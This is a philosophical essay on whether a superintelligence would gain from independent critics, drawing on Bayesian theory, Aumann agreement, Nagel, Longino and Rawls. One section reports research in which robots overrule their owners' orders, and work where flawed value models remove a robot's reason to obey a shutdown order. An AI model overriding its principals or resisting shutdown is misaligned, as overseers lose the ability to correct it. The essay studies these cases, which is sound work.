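A superintelligence could consider vastly more hypotheses than any human. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that the truth would still not be among them, because a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about. In their example, Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and his mind is big enough to hold every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand, so she is smaller than that world and cannot store a fully detailed model of it. Such a model would have to include Emmy herself, and her model of herself would have to be as big as she is.

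A model can also fail because the thing it predicts reacts to the prediction. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who has to map the future route of a road when the builders can see the map and will deliberately choose a different route. A central bank faces a milder version of this problem when it forecasts a bank run and the forecast prompts customers to withdraw their money.

This second difficulty is also a problem for pluralists, because a world with several independent superintelligences is harder for each of them to model than a world with only one. Each has to predict rivals as capable as itself, so pluralism would cause some of the errors it is supposed to correct. Theorists have designed ideal agents that can model one another using a reflective oracle, a device that answers at random where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. But Demski and Garrabrant note that these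 agents need unlimited processing power.

The argument from size is weaker than it looks, because a small mind might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, just as a short program can print a million digits of pi. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this. Such a mind would have the right hypothesis but could work out its consequences only roughly, as people do with the rules of chess. Its limit would be computation, so the removal test would no longer cleanly separate the two limits.

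Even if every hypothesis is strictly false, the error may be too small to matter. Suppose the reasoner with the coin allowed every whole percentage from 1 to 99. If the true figure were 45.5 per cent, the best hypothesis would diverge from the truth by about 0.00005 nats. With enough tosses the reasoner would become certain of a slightly false hypothesis, but nobody would lose much by trusting it.

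A finer scale doesn't help if the hypotheses leave out a whole factor. For example, a coin that lands on the same side as last time on 90 per cent of tosses still shows heads half the time over a long series. A reasoner who assumes that the tosses are independent therefore settles on 50 per cent, with a divergence of 0.368 nats per toss. Someone who looked at the previous toss would predict nine out of ten correctly. No fixed mixture of the 99 hypotheses would do this, because none of them includes the previous toss. The manager who thinks of the chairs gives head office a missing factor of this kind. The case for independent critics is therefore strongest where they introduce a new kind of hypothesis, but a superintelligence would probably be better than people at inventing those too.

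### A prior that covers every program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to leave nothing out. It treats every possible program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, as a hypothesis about what the reasoner will see next. Each program's credence is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each binary digit. That chance is 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> for a program of ℓ digits, so simple hypotheses receive more credence than complicated ones, but every program receives some.

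A Bayesian reasoner that gives a hypothesis h a prior of π(h) never predicts worse than h by more than ln(1/π(h)) nats in total. In the example of the 45 per cent coin, the reasoner never falls more than ln 2, or 0.69, nats behind the 60 per cent hypothesis, however many tosses there are. But it keeps falling further behind a mixture that was not in its class. Solomonoff's prior includes the mixture, because a program can compute it. It also includes the program that predicts 45 per cent and the one that predicts from the previous toss. If one of these programs is 200 binary digits long, a reasoner with this prior will fall at most 139 nats behind it, even over billions of tosses.

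Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a reasoner with this prior doesn't have to assume that the world is computable. In the long run, it predicts nearly as well as any computable method, whether or not the truth is among its hypotheses. This is the best available answer to the coin example. A defender of the compensation reply can argue that no group of people or machines following a computable procedure could predict the same data much better than this reasoner.

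However, nobody can build the reasoner. To calculate the prior exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs run forever without producing more output, and Alan Turing proved that no computer can do this in every case. An actual machine could try all programs up to some length for a limited time, but it would leave out longer and slower programs, so the truth might again lie outside its class.

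The guarantee also covers only prediction. Demski and Garrabrant warn that when the truth is outside the class, a reasoner's estimates of hidden causes can be badly wrong even if its predictions are good. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that uses this prior to choose actions, and the known proofs that it acts well all assume that the truth is inside the class. A patient deciding whether to take a drug needs to know what the drug causes, and a good forecast of who recovers may not be enough to establish that.

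AIXI also fails to model its own place in the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a dualist because it assumes that nothing in its environment can alter how it chooses. A power cut or a technician changing its hardware could easily make that assumption false. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that its hypotheses therefore exclude any world containing a second AIXI, even though AIXI was supposed to leave nothing out.

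Finally, somebody has to choose the universal machine. The length of a program depends on the language, and a hypothesis that takes 200 digits on one machine could take 1,200 on another. A translation program converts between the two, so with unlimited data the choice makes little difference to predictions. With limited data, the choice can determine which hypotheses seem simple, so two ideal reasoners can disagree about the same evidence. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) avoids an arbitrary choice by measuring complexity on the machine that the environment represents. Theorists studying an agent from outside can use this definition, but the agent would first have to know what its world is like.

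### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A real reasoner doesn't have to keep updating a fixed list of hypotheses, and good statisticians don't. Gelman and Shalizi contrast the scientist with an imaginary Bayesian agent who can only redistribute credence among the hypotheses it already has. The scientist also checks whether the winning hypothesis fits the data. In a posterior predictive check, she uses the fitted model to simulate new data and looks for ways the real data differ from the simulations.

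The reasoner who favours 60 per cent by 80,000 to 1 can easily check that hypothesis. If heads came up 60 per cent of the time, 100 tosses would produce 45 heads or fewer only about twice in a thousand attempts. The hypothesis fits badly even though it is strongly favoured over its only rival, and the reasoner can discover this alone, without anybody proposing an alternative.

Gelman's research on American voters followed this pattern. His team began with a model in which income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs showed that this model did not fit the data, so they let the effect differ between states and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they wanted to include ethnic groups, and the improved model also failed.

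Model checking is a serious reply to the argument from misspecification, but it has two weaknesses. First, the checker has to decide what to look for. The coin that tends to repeat itself would pass any check on the number of heads, but badly fail a check on how often one toss matched the next. Second, running many checks produces false alarms. A superintelligence could try millions of checks, but if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, a million would produce about a thousand false alarms, and it would need fresh data to tell which alarms were real.

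The other weakness is that a failed check does not supply a better hypothesis. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a failed check may leave the statistician with little guidance on how to build one. Gelman and Shalizi list Mercury's orbit among the signs that Newton's theory was in trouble before anyone had a replacement. Urbain Le Verrier reported the anomaly in 1859 and suspected unseen matter near the Sun. Einstein explained it in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Independent physicists with different ideas were useful during those 56 years. A superintelligence might have needed far less time, but it would still have had to invent the new theory after noticing that the old one failed.

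A reasoner whose hypotheses may all be wrong could add "none of the above" to the list. To update the probability of that option, the reasoner would have to say how probable the evidence is if none of the other hypotheses is true. Gelman and Shalizi think that nobody can generally calculate this, and that even if someone could, the extra hypothesis would change the results substantially.

### Partial hypotheses and mixing by one reasoner

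In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor began publishing work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory meant to let a reasoner use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions, and the reasoner chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across that set.

The 45 per cent coin shows both the benefit and the drawback of this approach. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the coin lands heads. The Bayesian who has become certain of 60 per cent would pay up to 60p for it, although it is worth 45p, and could lose nearly 15p a time on average. An infra-Bayesian reasoner whose single hypothesis is "somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent" would pay at most 20p, and so could not lose in the long run. But it would pay at most 40p for a ticket on tails, which is worth 55p, so it would miss a good bet if somebody offered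 one for 50p. The true probability also has to fall within the reasoner's range. If the coin landed heads 70 per cent of the time, the reasoner would still pay up to 40p for a ticket on tails, which would be worth only 30p.

Researchers have begun to turn this idea into algorithms. One kind of model in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) restricts only what can happen after the action it recommends in each situation and allows anything to happen after the others. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage over standard methods in the worst case. The approach is designed for the worst case, so an advantage there is weaker evidence about how such agents would do on average.

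A single reasoner can also mix models. A mind that held both coin hypotheses could use stacking and keep its credence from collapsing onto 60 per cent, so the mathematics of diversity requires several models but not several people. This defeats the simplest pluralist use of Masegosa's bound. A pluralist can still say that independent people would come up with models that a single mind would not, but this raises the separate question of whether one mind can generate real variety by itself. Yao and colleagues also observe that a larger model containing all the candidates would in principle be better than averaging them, and that statisticians often average because building the larger model takes too much thought and computation. To that extent, the advantage of combining separate models comes from bounded rationality, because a reasoner capable of more thought and computation could build the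 larger model.

### When a robot should obey a mistaken human

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied these questions in an early model of a robot and its owner. The owner knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot knows that it should serve her preferences but has to infer them from her orders. The probability that she orders action a is proportional to

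e<sup>value of a / β</sup>.

When β is close to zero, she nearly always orders what is best for her, and when β is very large, her orders are almost random. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as price or size, and the robot has to estimate the weights.

If the robot's model is correct, the compensation reply holds. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and that it does better unless its owner is perfectly rational. The more mistakes the owner makes, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling her. It needs her orders at first to learn her preferences, but in the end it follows only the orders that are right.

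The result changes when the robot's model lacks a feature that the owner cares about. Suppose a robot judges coffee only by price and size, and a café sells a small cheap cup, a medium one at a middling price and a large expensive one. The owner orders the medium because it is the only decaffeinated coffee. The medium cup is never the best of the three, whatever weights the robot gives to price and size, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings her something else. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient robot.

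Milli and colleagues also found a warning sign that a robot's model is missing something. Their robot adopts whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable. After one order, it should agree with the owner unless no preferences in its model could explain that order. In their test, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked how many of them its model could explain individually. Unless the model could explain nearly all of them, the robot concluded that something was missing and kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

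In this model, faster calculation would not make deference less valuable, because the owner's orders depend on something that the robot cannot represent. But the owner knows her own preferences perfectly, and no critic has that kind of access to the answer to a question of physics or economics. The robot could also largely protect itself by starting with more features, which a superintelligence would be well suited to do. Milli and colleagues recommended richer models for this reason, along with a bias towards obedience until the models improve.

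Later work followed up both the danger and the warning sign. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives similar cases in which programmers' mistakes in the robot's model of human values removed its reason to obey an order to shut down. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), by Andreea Bobu and colleagues, describes a robot arm that people could push to correct its movements. The robot learned less from a push that none of its hypotheses about what the person wanted explained well. This kept it from drawing the wrong conclusion, but it could not learn what the person wanted until somebody added the missing feature to its model.

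## No neutral standpoint

Two reasoners can consider the same hypotheses, make no mistakes and still disagree because they started from different priors. Pluralists often conclude that no single reasoner, however capable, can judge on behalf of all, since every reasoner has to start from some prior. The best formal answer to them comes from two theorems that describe conditions under which the starting prior stops mattering.

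### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if their evidence is quite different. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

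We can turn one of Aumann's examples into a card game. A dealer draws one of four cards, A, B, C or D, and Ann and Ben have to say how likely it is that the card is A or D. The dealer tells Ann only whether the card is from the pair A and B or the pair C and D. He tells Ben only whether it is D. Both know these rules, and the card is A.

1. Ann knows that the card is A or B, so her answer is 1/2. Ben knows that it is A, B or C, so his is 1/3.
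2. Each can work out the other's answer, and yet they disagree. This is possible because the answers are not common knowledge. As far as Ben knows, the card could be C, and in that case Ann could not tell whether his answer was 1/3 or 1.
3. Ben announces 1/3, which tells Ann that the card is not D. If it were C, she would now know that, and her answer would fall to zero.
4. Ann announces that her answer is still 1/2. Ben concludes that the card is A or B, and his answer becomes 1/2 as well.

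The general proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. Ann's evidence divides this set into cases, and her posterior must be the same number in every case, or it would not be common knowledge. Her average posterior over the whole set is therefore that number too. The same is true of Ben. Both averages are the probability of the same event within the same set, calculated from the same prior, so they are equal, and so are the two posteriors.

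This strongly supports the compensation reply. If two people share a prior and still disagree after a full exchange of opinions, at least one of them has reasoned badly or does not trust the other to reason well. Ideal reasoners would need one another only as sources of evidence. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily, which might be evidence that their priors differ. He did not think this conclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic biases like those Tversky and Kahneman had found. On that explanation, disagreement lasts because of cognitive limits, as the compensation reply holds.

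People can agree without pooling what they know, though. In a two-player version of the earlier puzzle about cards marked 0 or 1, Ann and Ben would both put the chance of an odd sum at 1/2. They would agree at once and learn nothing, although their two cards together would show whether the sum was odd. People can also agree on something false. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses this kind of agreement as a model of AI safety, in which the aim is for an AI system to come to agree with a human about whatever the human already prefers. Reaching that agreement would not show that the human's preferences were wise.

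The theorem also depends heavily on the common prior. Aumann took the idea from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* points out that two people with a common prior would need the same probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence. Even two reasoners who used Solomonoff's all-inclusive prior would not have a common prior if they measured simplicity on different machines.

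A shared prior is not quite enough to guarantee agreement either. Harvey Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies further assumptions in the proof, including that the two people commonly know which prior they share and that both update by Bayes' rule. Two superintelligences from rival laboratories might find it hard to establish this about each other.

### How evidence brings different priors together

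Evidence can sometimes make up for the lack of a common prior. The two managers with the short till started with credences of 0.5 and 0.1 that the cashier was stealing. Suppose the till is short on 32 of 40 evenings. For both managers, this multiplies the odds of theft by about 2,230, which raises the first manager's credence to 0.9996 and the second's to 0.996. Their odds still differ by a factor of nine, but that now makes little difference to their credences.

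David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, presents it in terms of two people who see the same growing stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question they are considering. If the first person gives zero probability to everything that the second gives zero probability, then the first is certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities across all these questions will approach zero.

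The condition about zeros is called absolute continuity. It allows one person to start at 99 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, but not one at a millionth and the other at zero. Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires it. Ann and Ben could satisfy it by giving every possibility a credence above zero, but nobody can do this when the possibilities form a continuum, as the exact durations of a boxing match do. Nielsen and Stewart also prove that under a somewhat weaker condition, a person can be certain only that the two will either reach consensus or polarise.

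In the short run, shared evidence can drive people apart. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, one person thinks a claim is 10 per cent likely to be true and another thinks it is 90 per cent likely. They are offered a bet on a fair coin that pays out if the claim is true and the coin lands heads, or if the claim is false and the coin lands tails. Both think they have a 50 per cent chance of winning. When the coin lands heads, the bet pays only if the claim is true, so one now puts the chance of winning at 10 per cent and the other at 90. Neither has made a mistake. They disagreed about the claim from the start, but this made no difference to their estimates for the bet until they saw the coin. Agreement on one question is therefore weak evidence that two reasoners share a prior.

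### When both observers can predict the data

A merging theorem helps only if the evidence settles the question. Suppose a well is either safe or contaminated, and a testing kit gives one reading a day. Over a long period, 70 per cent of the readings are "safe". Ann is sure that the kit is right 70 per cent of the time. Ben is sure that somebody wired it backwards, so that it is wrong 70 per cent of the time. Both start with even odds on the well. After 100 readings, 70 of them "safe", Ann's odds that the well is safe are

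(0.7/0.3)<sup>70 − 30</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 1.

Ben's odds that it is contaminated are the same. With unlimited readings, they become certain of opposite conclusions, even though both give the next reading a 70 per cent chance of being "safe".

They need not be so dogmatic. Suppose Ann gives 99 per cent credence to the kit being wired correctly and 1 per cent to its being wired backwards, and Ben does the opposite. Ann's credence that the well is safe will climb towards 99 per cent and stay there, while Ben's will fall towards 1 per cent. A safe well with a correctly wired kit produces the same pattern of readings as a contaminated well with a backwards one, so no number of readings can help them decide between the two.

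Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied observers who are unsure how to interpret their signals. They proved that a vanishingly small amount of this uncertainty can prevent agreement. For example, suppose that Ann and Ben both think the wiring is correct. Ann is almost sure that the kit's accuracy is very close to 75.1 per cent, and Ben is almost sure that it is very close to 74.9. Each allows a tiny chance that the accuracy could be anything, in which case the readings are no evidence about the well.

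If 75.1 per cent of the readings are "safe", Ann becomes almost certain that the well is safe. Ben did not expect that figure, so he decides that the kit is useless and goes back to his prior. If the figure is 74.9 per cent, they swap roles. So each expects to find the truth and expects the other to miss it. If their priors that the well is safe were 1/3 and 2/3, they would always end up at least about a third apart, and each would expect an average gap of 5/9.

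Few people have opinions with such sharp edges, and Acemoglu and colleagues also describe cases where agreement survives. In one family of examples, a little uncertainty about the kit's accuracy doesn't undermine agreement if it follows a bell curve, which makes large errors very improbable. It does undermine agreement if large errors are more probable, as they are for someone who is also unsure how uncertain to be. Even in the sharp-edged case, the two observers' opinions come closer before they separate. With accuracies known to about three decimal places, the expected gap starts to grow rapidly after some 30 readings.

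Doubting the instrument is often sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for radioactive residue in a country. Finding it at three sites would look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but if the inspectors found it in every building, they would suspect their equipment.

Ann and Ben can also become certain of opposite conclusions when neither thinks the wiring is backwards. In another example from the same paper, with numbers added here, Ann thinks the kit is right at least 75 per cent of the time about any well. Ben agrees about safe wells but thinks it is right at least 99 per cent of the time about contaminated ones. If 24.5 per cent of the readings are "safe", Ann concludes that the well is contaminated. Ben did not expect this figure from either kind of well, but he thinks a contaminated well is even less likely to produce it than a safe one, so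 he becomes certain that the well is safe.

Under the removal test, Ann and Ben would still disagree with unlimited computing power and unlimited readings, but a different sort of evidence would end the disagreement. If they tried the kit on bottled water, they would soon know how somebody had wired it, and a superintelligence would surely think of this test. The problem is serious only where no such check exists. Acemoglu and colleagues mention economists judging a proposed policy, who need to know the effect of that policy and may not be able to learn it from other researchers' estimates for similar ones.

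Ben is useful to Ann even if he is wrong about the wiring. The readings match what she expects, so they would not prompt her to test the kit. His disagreement shows her that her conclusion depends on an assumption about the kit.

### Nagel, Longino and Rawls

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher of science Helen Longino argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only given background assumptions. One of her examples is the chipped stones found near the remains of early humans. Some anthropologists took them for weapons that men used in hunting, and others for tools that women used to dig up and prepare plants. The stones alone favour neither reading. Researchers who all hold the same assumption tend not to notice it, so they need critics who do not share it. Longino also thought that criticism works only if a community has places to publish it, some shared standards, a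 willingness to change its mind, and rough equality of intellectual authority.

Her argument concerns a factual question, what the evidence shows about the past, although values can affect which assumptions people find natural. Ann and Ben's well is a clear parallel, but she was describing human communities. A superintelligence would have assumptions too, but it would not necessarily be as blind to them as people are.

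Thomas Nagel was interested in what any objective account leaves out. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he described objectivity as a series of steps. At each step, a person steps back from how things appear to her and forms a new picture that includes her and explains those appearances. Physics, for example, explains why a tomato looks red by describing light and eyes, without relying on how red looks to anybody. The steps lead towards what Nagel called the view from nowhere, a view from no particular position.

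Nagel thought this view could never be complete. In an earlier essay, he argued that no physical description of a bat would tell us what it is like to find one's way by echoes. His argument concerns concepts as well as facts about experience, since he thought a creature can fully grasp such facts only if its own experience is similar enough. He made a related claim about values. Someone who badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to try, but it does not follow that everyone else has a reason to want them to succeed.

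Some standpoints are still more objective than others. Nagel believed that reality probably extends beyond what humans can conceive. He compared us to people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can never understand Maxwell's equations, and suggested that there could be higher beings who understand things we never could. Their view would be more objective than ours, even if it was still incomplete.

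In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked why free and reasonable people go on disagreeing about religion, morality and politics. He set aside prejudice, self-interest and wilful blindness, and listed six remaining causes, which he called the burdens of judgement. They concern facts, values and concepts, so greater reasoning ability would not affect them all in the same way.

| Burden of judgement | Mainly concerns | Would greater capability remove it? |
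|---|---|---|
| The evidence is complex and conflicting | Facts | Largely, where the evidence is available |
| People agree on what is relevant but give it different weight | Values | Not obviously |
| Concepts are vague and have hard cases | Concepts | No, though a better reasoner could spot the ambiguity |
| A person's whole experience shapes how they weigh evidence and values | Facts and values | Partly, since wider experience helps but some prior remains |
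| There are different kinds of moral consideration on both sides | Values | Not obviously |
| No society has room for every value | Values | No, though better planning might make more room |

Questions of fact and value are often hard to separate. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a paper on AI assistants, describes disagreements that facts cannot resolve because people disagree partly about which facts matter. Two people can accept the same forecast of a dam's effects and still disagree about whether flooding a village matters more than cheaper electricity.

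Rawls used the burdens of judgement to argue for toleration, and against using state power to impose a doctrine that reasonable people can reject. He did not claim that disagreement helps people find the truth. A superintelligence could have the right answer and still lack the authority to impose it.

### The Axiom of Rational Convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, apply this kind of doubt to AI. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the opinions were their own. They think that much research on AI safety assumes an Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational agents with enough time, information, reasoning ability and freedom from bias would all arrive at the same correct beliefs, values or plans. They attribute it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligence should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated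 volition, roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be.

Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Mathematicians can replace Euclid's assumption and get a different but consistent geometry, and safety researchers could likewise drop the assumption of convergence. They would then treat disagreement as permanent and rely on courts, legislatures and habits of compromise to keep it peaceful. Communities could adapt AI systems to their own norms, and many overlapping authorities would govern the systems.

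Leibo and colleagues support this with evidence that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. This is weak evidence about ideal reasoners for the reason Aumann gave: these people still have biases, and none has had unlimited time. The comparison with geometry does not settle the matter either, because although Euclid's assumption is optional in mathematics, a surveyor still has to find out whether the ground is flat. Leibo and colleagues accept something close to this when they call convergence a question to study empirically.

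Yudkowsky's proposal also partly answers the criticism from Leibo and colleagues. In his definition, the volition counts "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", a clause they leave out when they quote him. He therefore made convergence a condition for acting rather than assuming it would happen. But if people's extrapolated wishes converged on very little, the superintelligence would have little to guide it, and where they did converge, it would still put those hypothetical wishes ahead of what people actually say they want.

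Leibo and colleagues reject the axiom for both facts and values. They argue that standards of evidence are norms that vary between cultures, and they refuse to assume that people will converge on any kind of question. Later they accept that better information and discussion could resolve some disagreements, while others come from incompatible values. That seems right to me, but it brings back much of the distinction between fact and opinion that they had played down. A society might need permanent institutions to handle disputes about fairness but not disputes about the boiling point of water.

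Their main concern is how people can live together, so most of their case is about preventing conflict. Even if that case succeeds, it supports keeping many centres of power but doesn't yet give a reason to expect them to make fewer errors than one superintelligence.

### What the pluralist still has to show

Every flat map distorts the globe, but a sailor is better off with one good chart than with ten bad ones. In the same way, a superintelligence's standpoint could be partial and still be more accurate than all the others. To show that it would gain from independent parties, each of these arguments needs a further premise:

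- For the argument from lasting disagreement about signals, the premise is that no other test is available, or that the superintelligence would not think of looking for one.
- Nagel's argument requires that facts visible only from other standpoints matter to the decision, and that the people who occupy those standpoints cannot simply report them, as the wearer of Dewey's pinching shoe can.
- Longino's requires critics with assumptions that the superintelligence neither shares nor thinks to question. They must also understand its reasoning well enough to find the weak point, which Rost's work on gaps in capability gives reason to doubt.
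- Rawls's requires that questions of value have answers that people can get wrong, and that a more capable reasoner would not be much better at finding them.
- The argument of Leibo and colleagues requires that institutions for managing conflict also improve people's judgements.

The premise about values creates a problem for the pluralist whether or not questions of value have correct answers. If a question of value has no correct answer, several parties may settle it more fairly than one, but they have no error to correct. If it has a correct answer, a superintelligence might be the best at finding it. The pluralist has a stronger case on questions about what particular people value, because those questions have answers and the people concerned are unusually well placed to give them. But this is again an advantage in access to information, and it does not depend on whether any standpoint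 is neutral.

A superintelligence might also adopt other standpoints in turn, as a barrister prepares the other side's case. Starting from one standpoint does not rule this out. The pluralist would have to add that the superintelligence's own assumptions would distort its versions of the others.

Bringing many standpoints together does not produce a neutral one either. Suppose one member of a panel gives a treaty a 99 per cent chance of holding and another gives it 50 per cent. The panel's verdict is about 75 per cent if it averages the probabilities, and about 91 per cent if it averages the logarithms of the odds. Somebody has to choose both the rule and the panel. Longino's conditions have the same difficulty, because a community needs some shared standards before it can decide which criticisms deserve an answer.

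Pluralists can reply that independent parties do not always need a joint verdict, and that acting on different judgements can produce new evidence. If Ann's village keeps drinking from the well and Ben's village stops, they may learn from the number of people who fall ill what they could not learn from the readings. However, a single reasoner could learn the same thing more safely with a better kit. Some decisions also cannot be divided in this way, since a country cannot both sign a treaty and refuse it to compare the results.

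## Errors a reasoner cannot find by checking itself

A superintelligence could check its own work far more often than any outside critic could. Repeated checking removes slips, which differ from one check to the next, but leaves faults in the checker's own method. A clerk who reads a badly written 7 as a 1 has such a fault. Suppose he slips in one addition out of ten, and in one set of accounts out of fifty he misreads the same figure every time. If he knows only about the slips and gets the same total three times, he will put the chance of an error at one in a thousand or less. The real chance is about one in fifty, and a hundred more checks would not lower it. A second clerk who misreads just as many figures, but different ones, would catch nearly all of these errors.

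### A faculty that tests itself

The philosopher William Alston studied the general problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Suppose a woman tests whether her eyesight is reliable. She notes that at noon she seemed to see a cup and there was a cup, that at one o'clock she seemed to see a dog and there was a dog, and so on. Her eyesight gets a perfect score, but she used it to check that the cup and the dog were there.

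Alston pointed out that this is not ordinary circular reasoning, because the conclusion is not among the premises. He also allowed that the argument could justify its conclusion if her eyesight is reliable. But someone who consults a crystal ball can compile an equally perfect record by checking the ball's answers against the ball, so passing such a check does not distinguish a reliable faculty from an unreliable one.

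Checking a faculty against itself can still reveal errors that make its results conflict, but not errors that are consistent. For example, a stick looks bent in water and straight out of it, so a careful observer can learn from sight alone that sight sometimes misleads.

Alston's problem of epistemic circularity affects groups as well as individuals. A community that checks one person's eyesight against another's still relies on eyesight, and nobody can test reasoning without reasoning. So circularity by itself is not an argument for pluralism. Other people can help a reasoner find errors only to the extent that their faults differ from the reasoner's.

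### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be right

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. She is coherent if her probabilities obey the rules of probability and she updates them by Bayes' rule. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast must be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run.

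The proof concerns her errors. Count rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, and subtract the forecast from the outcome.

1. Her forecast is the average outcome she expects, so she expects each error to be zero on average.
2. When she makes tomorrow's forecast, she already knows today's error and has learned whatever she can from it. In her view, then, today's error tells her nothing about the direction of tomorrow's.
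3. Errors like these tend to cancel out. The standard deviation of their average over *n* days is at most 0.5/√*n*, which is half a percentage point after 10,000 days.
4. As *n* grows, she becomes certain that the average will approach zero. The same holds for any set of days that she picks by a rule using only past information, such as the days on which she forecast 70 per cent.

A forecaster that is certain it will be well calibrated may be quite wrong. Before the first toss, the reasoner who allowed only a 20 or 60 per cent chance of heads was certain that its forecasts would match the results. The coin landed heads 45 per cent of the time, and the reasoner settled on 60, as Berk's result predicts. After 10,000 tosses it could see the mismatch in the record. But if it kept to Bayes' rule, it would still expect its next 10,000 forecasts to be well calibrated, because the calibration theorem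 applies again after any evidence the reasoner considered possible. Dawid regarded this as a difficulty for the theory of coherence, since real forecasters are often badly calibrated.

The second step fails if the forecaster never learns the outcomes. Someone who predicts the fate of 100 fifty-year treaties can coherently suspect that she is too optimistic about all of them. She can allow for some bias, but she has no record from which to estimate how much.

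### Belot's charge of arrogance

Related theorems concern hypotheses instead of forecasts. They show that a Bayesian who sees an endless series of coin tosses is certain that her credence in any hypothesis about the series will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argued that this counts against Bayesianism as an account of rationality because it makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

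Suppose the Bayesian is considering the hypothesis that the coin will eventually stop landing heads. She is open-minded, in the sense that whatever has happened so far, some further run of tosses would raise her credence above a half and another would lower it below a half. For simplicity, suppose that long runs of tails raise it and long runs of heads lower it. An adversary could show her tails until she thinks heads have probably stopped, then heads until she changes her mind, then tails again, and so on for ever. The hypothesis is false, since heads never stop, but she repeatedly comes to think it is probably true.

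An open-minded Bayesian gives zero probability to the set of sequences on which she would fail. Yet any finite run of tosses can continue into a sequence in that set, and topologists would call the set's members typical. Belot concludes that open-minded Bayesians fail on typical sequences while being certain that they will succeed.

However, typical sequences are not necessarily likely. By the same standard, the share of heads in a typical sequence of coin tosses swings forever between almost none and almost all, and nobody expects that of a real coin. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) adds that the worry largely disappears when the question concerns a large but finite number of observations. A Bayesian can be certain of converging to the truth in the limit and still give a substantial probability to being wrong after, say, a million tosses.

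Another reply gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. The theorem depends on this rule, and without it a Bayesian can be less than certain that she will reach the truth. Nielsen and Stewart develop this reply, which extends an idea of Adam Elga's, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the supposedly modest credences they propose can approach certainty in a false hypothesis. To the reasoner, this would look the same as growing certainty of a truth.

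Under these theorems, a Bayesian can still doubt somebody else. A second reasoner who gives some credence to 45 per cent would soon expect the first one's forecasts to be 15 points too high. Different priors keep people from agreeing, but they also let one person predict another's failure. The first reasoner could learn from the second's warning only if its own prior allowed that the second might be right. A broader prior would help it use the warning, though it would then be less likely to need one.

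### Rational self-doubt

Andy Egan and Adam Elga considered a more everyday form of the question in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005). They distinguished an unreliable faculty, whose answers have little to do with the truth, from an anti-reliable one, whose answers tend to be wrong. A walker who learns that her compass points in random directions should ignore it, but if she learns that it always points south, she should keep using it and read it in reverse.

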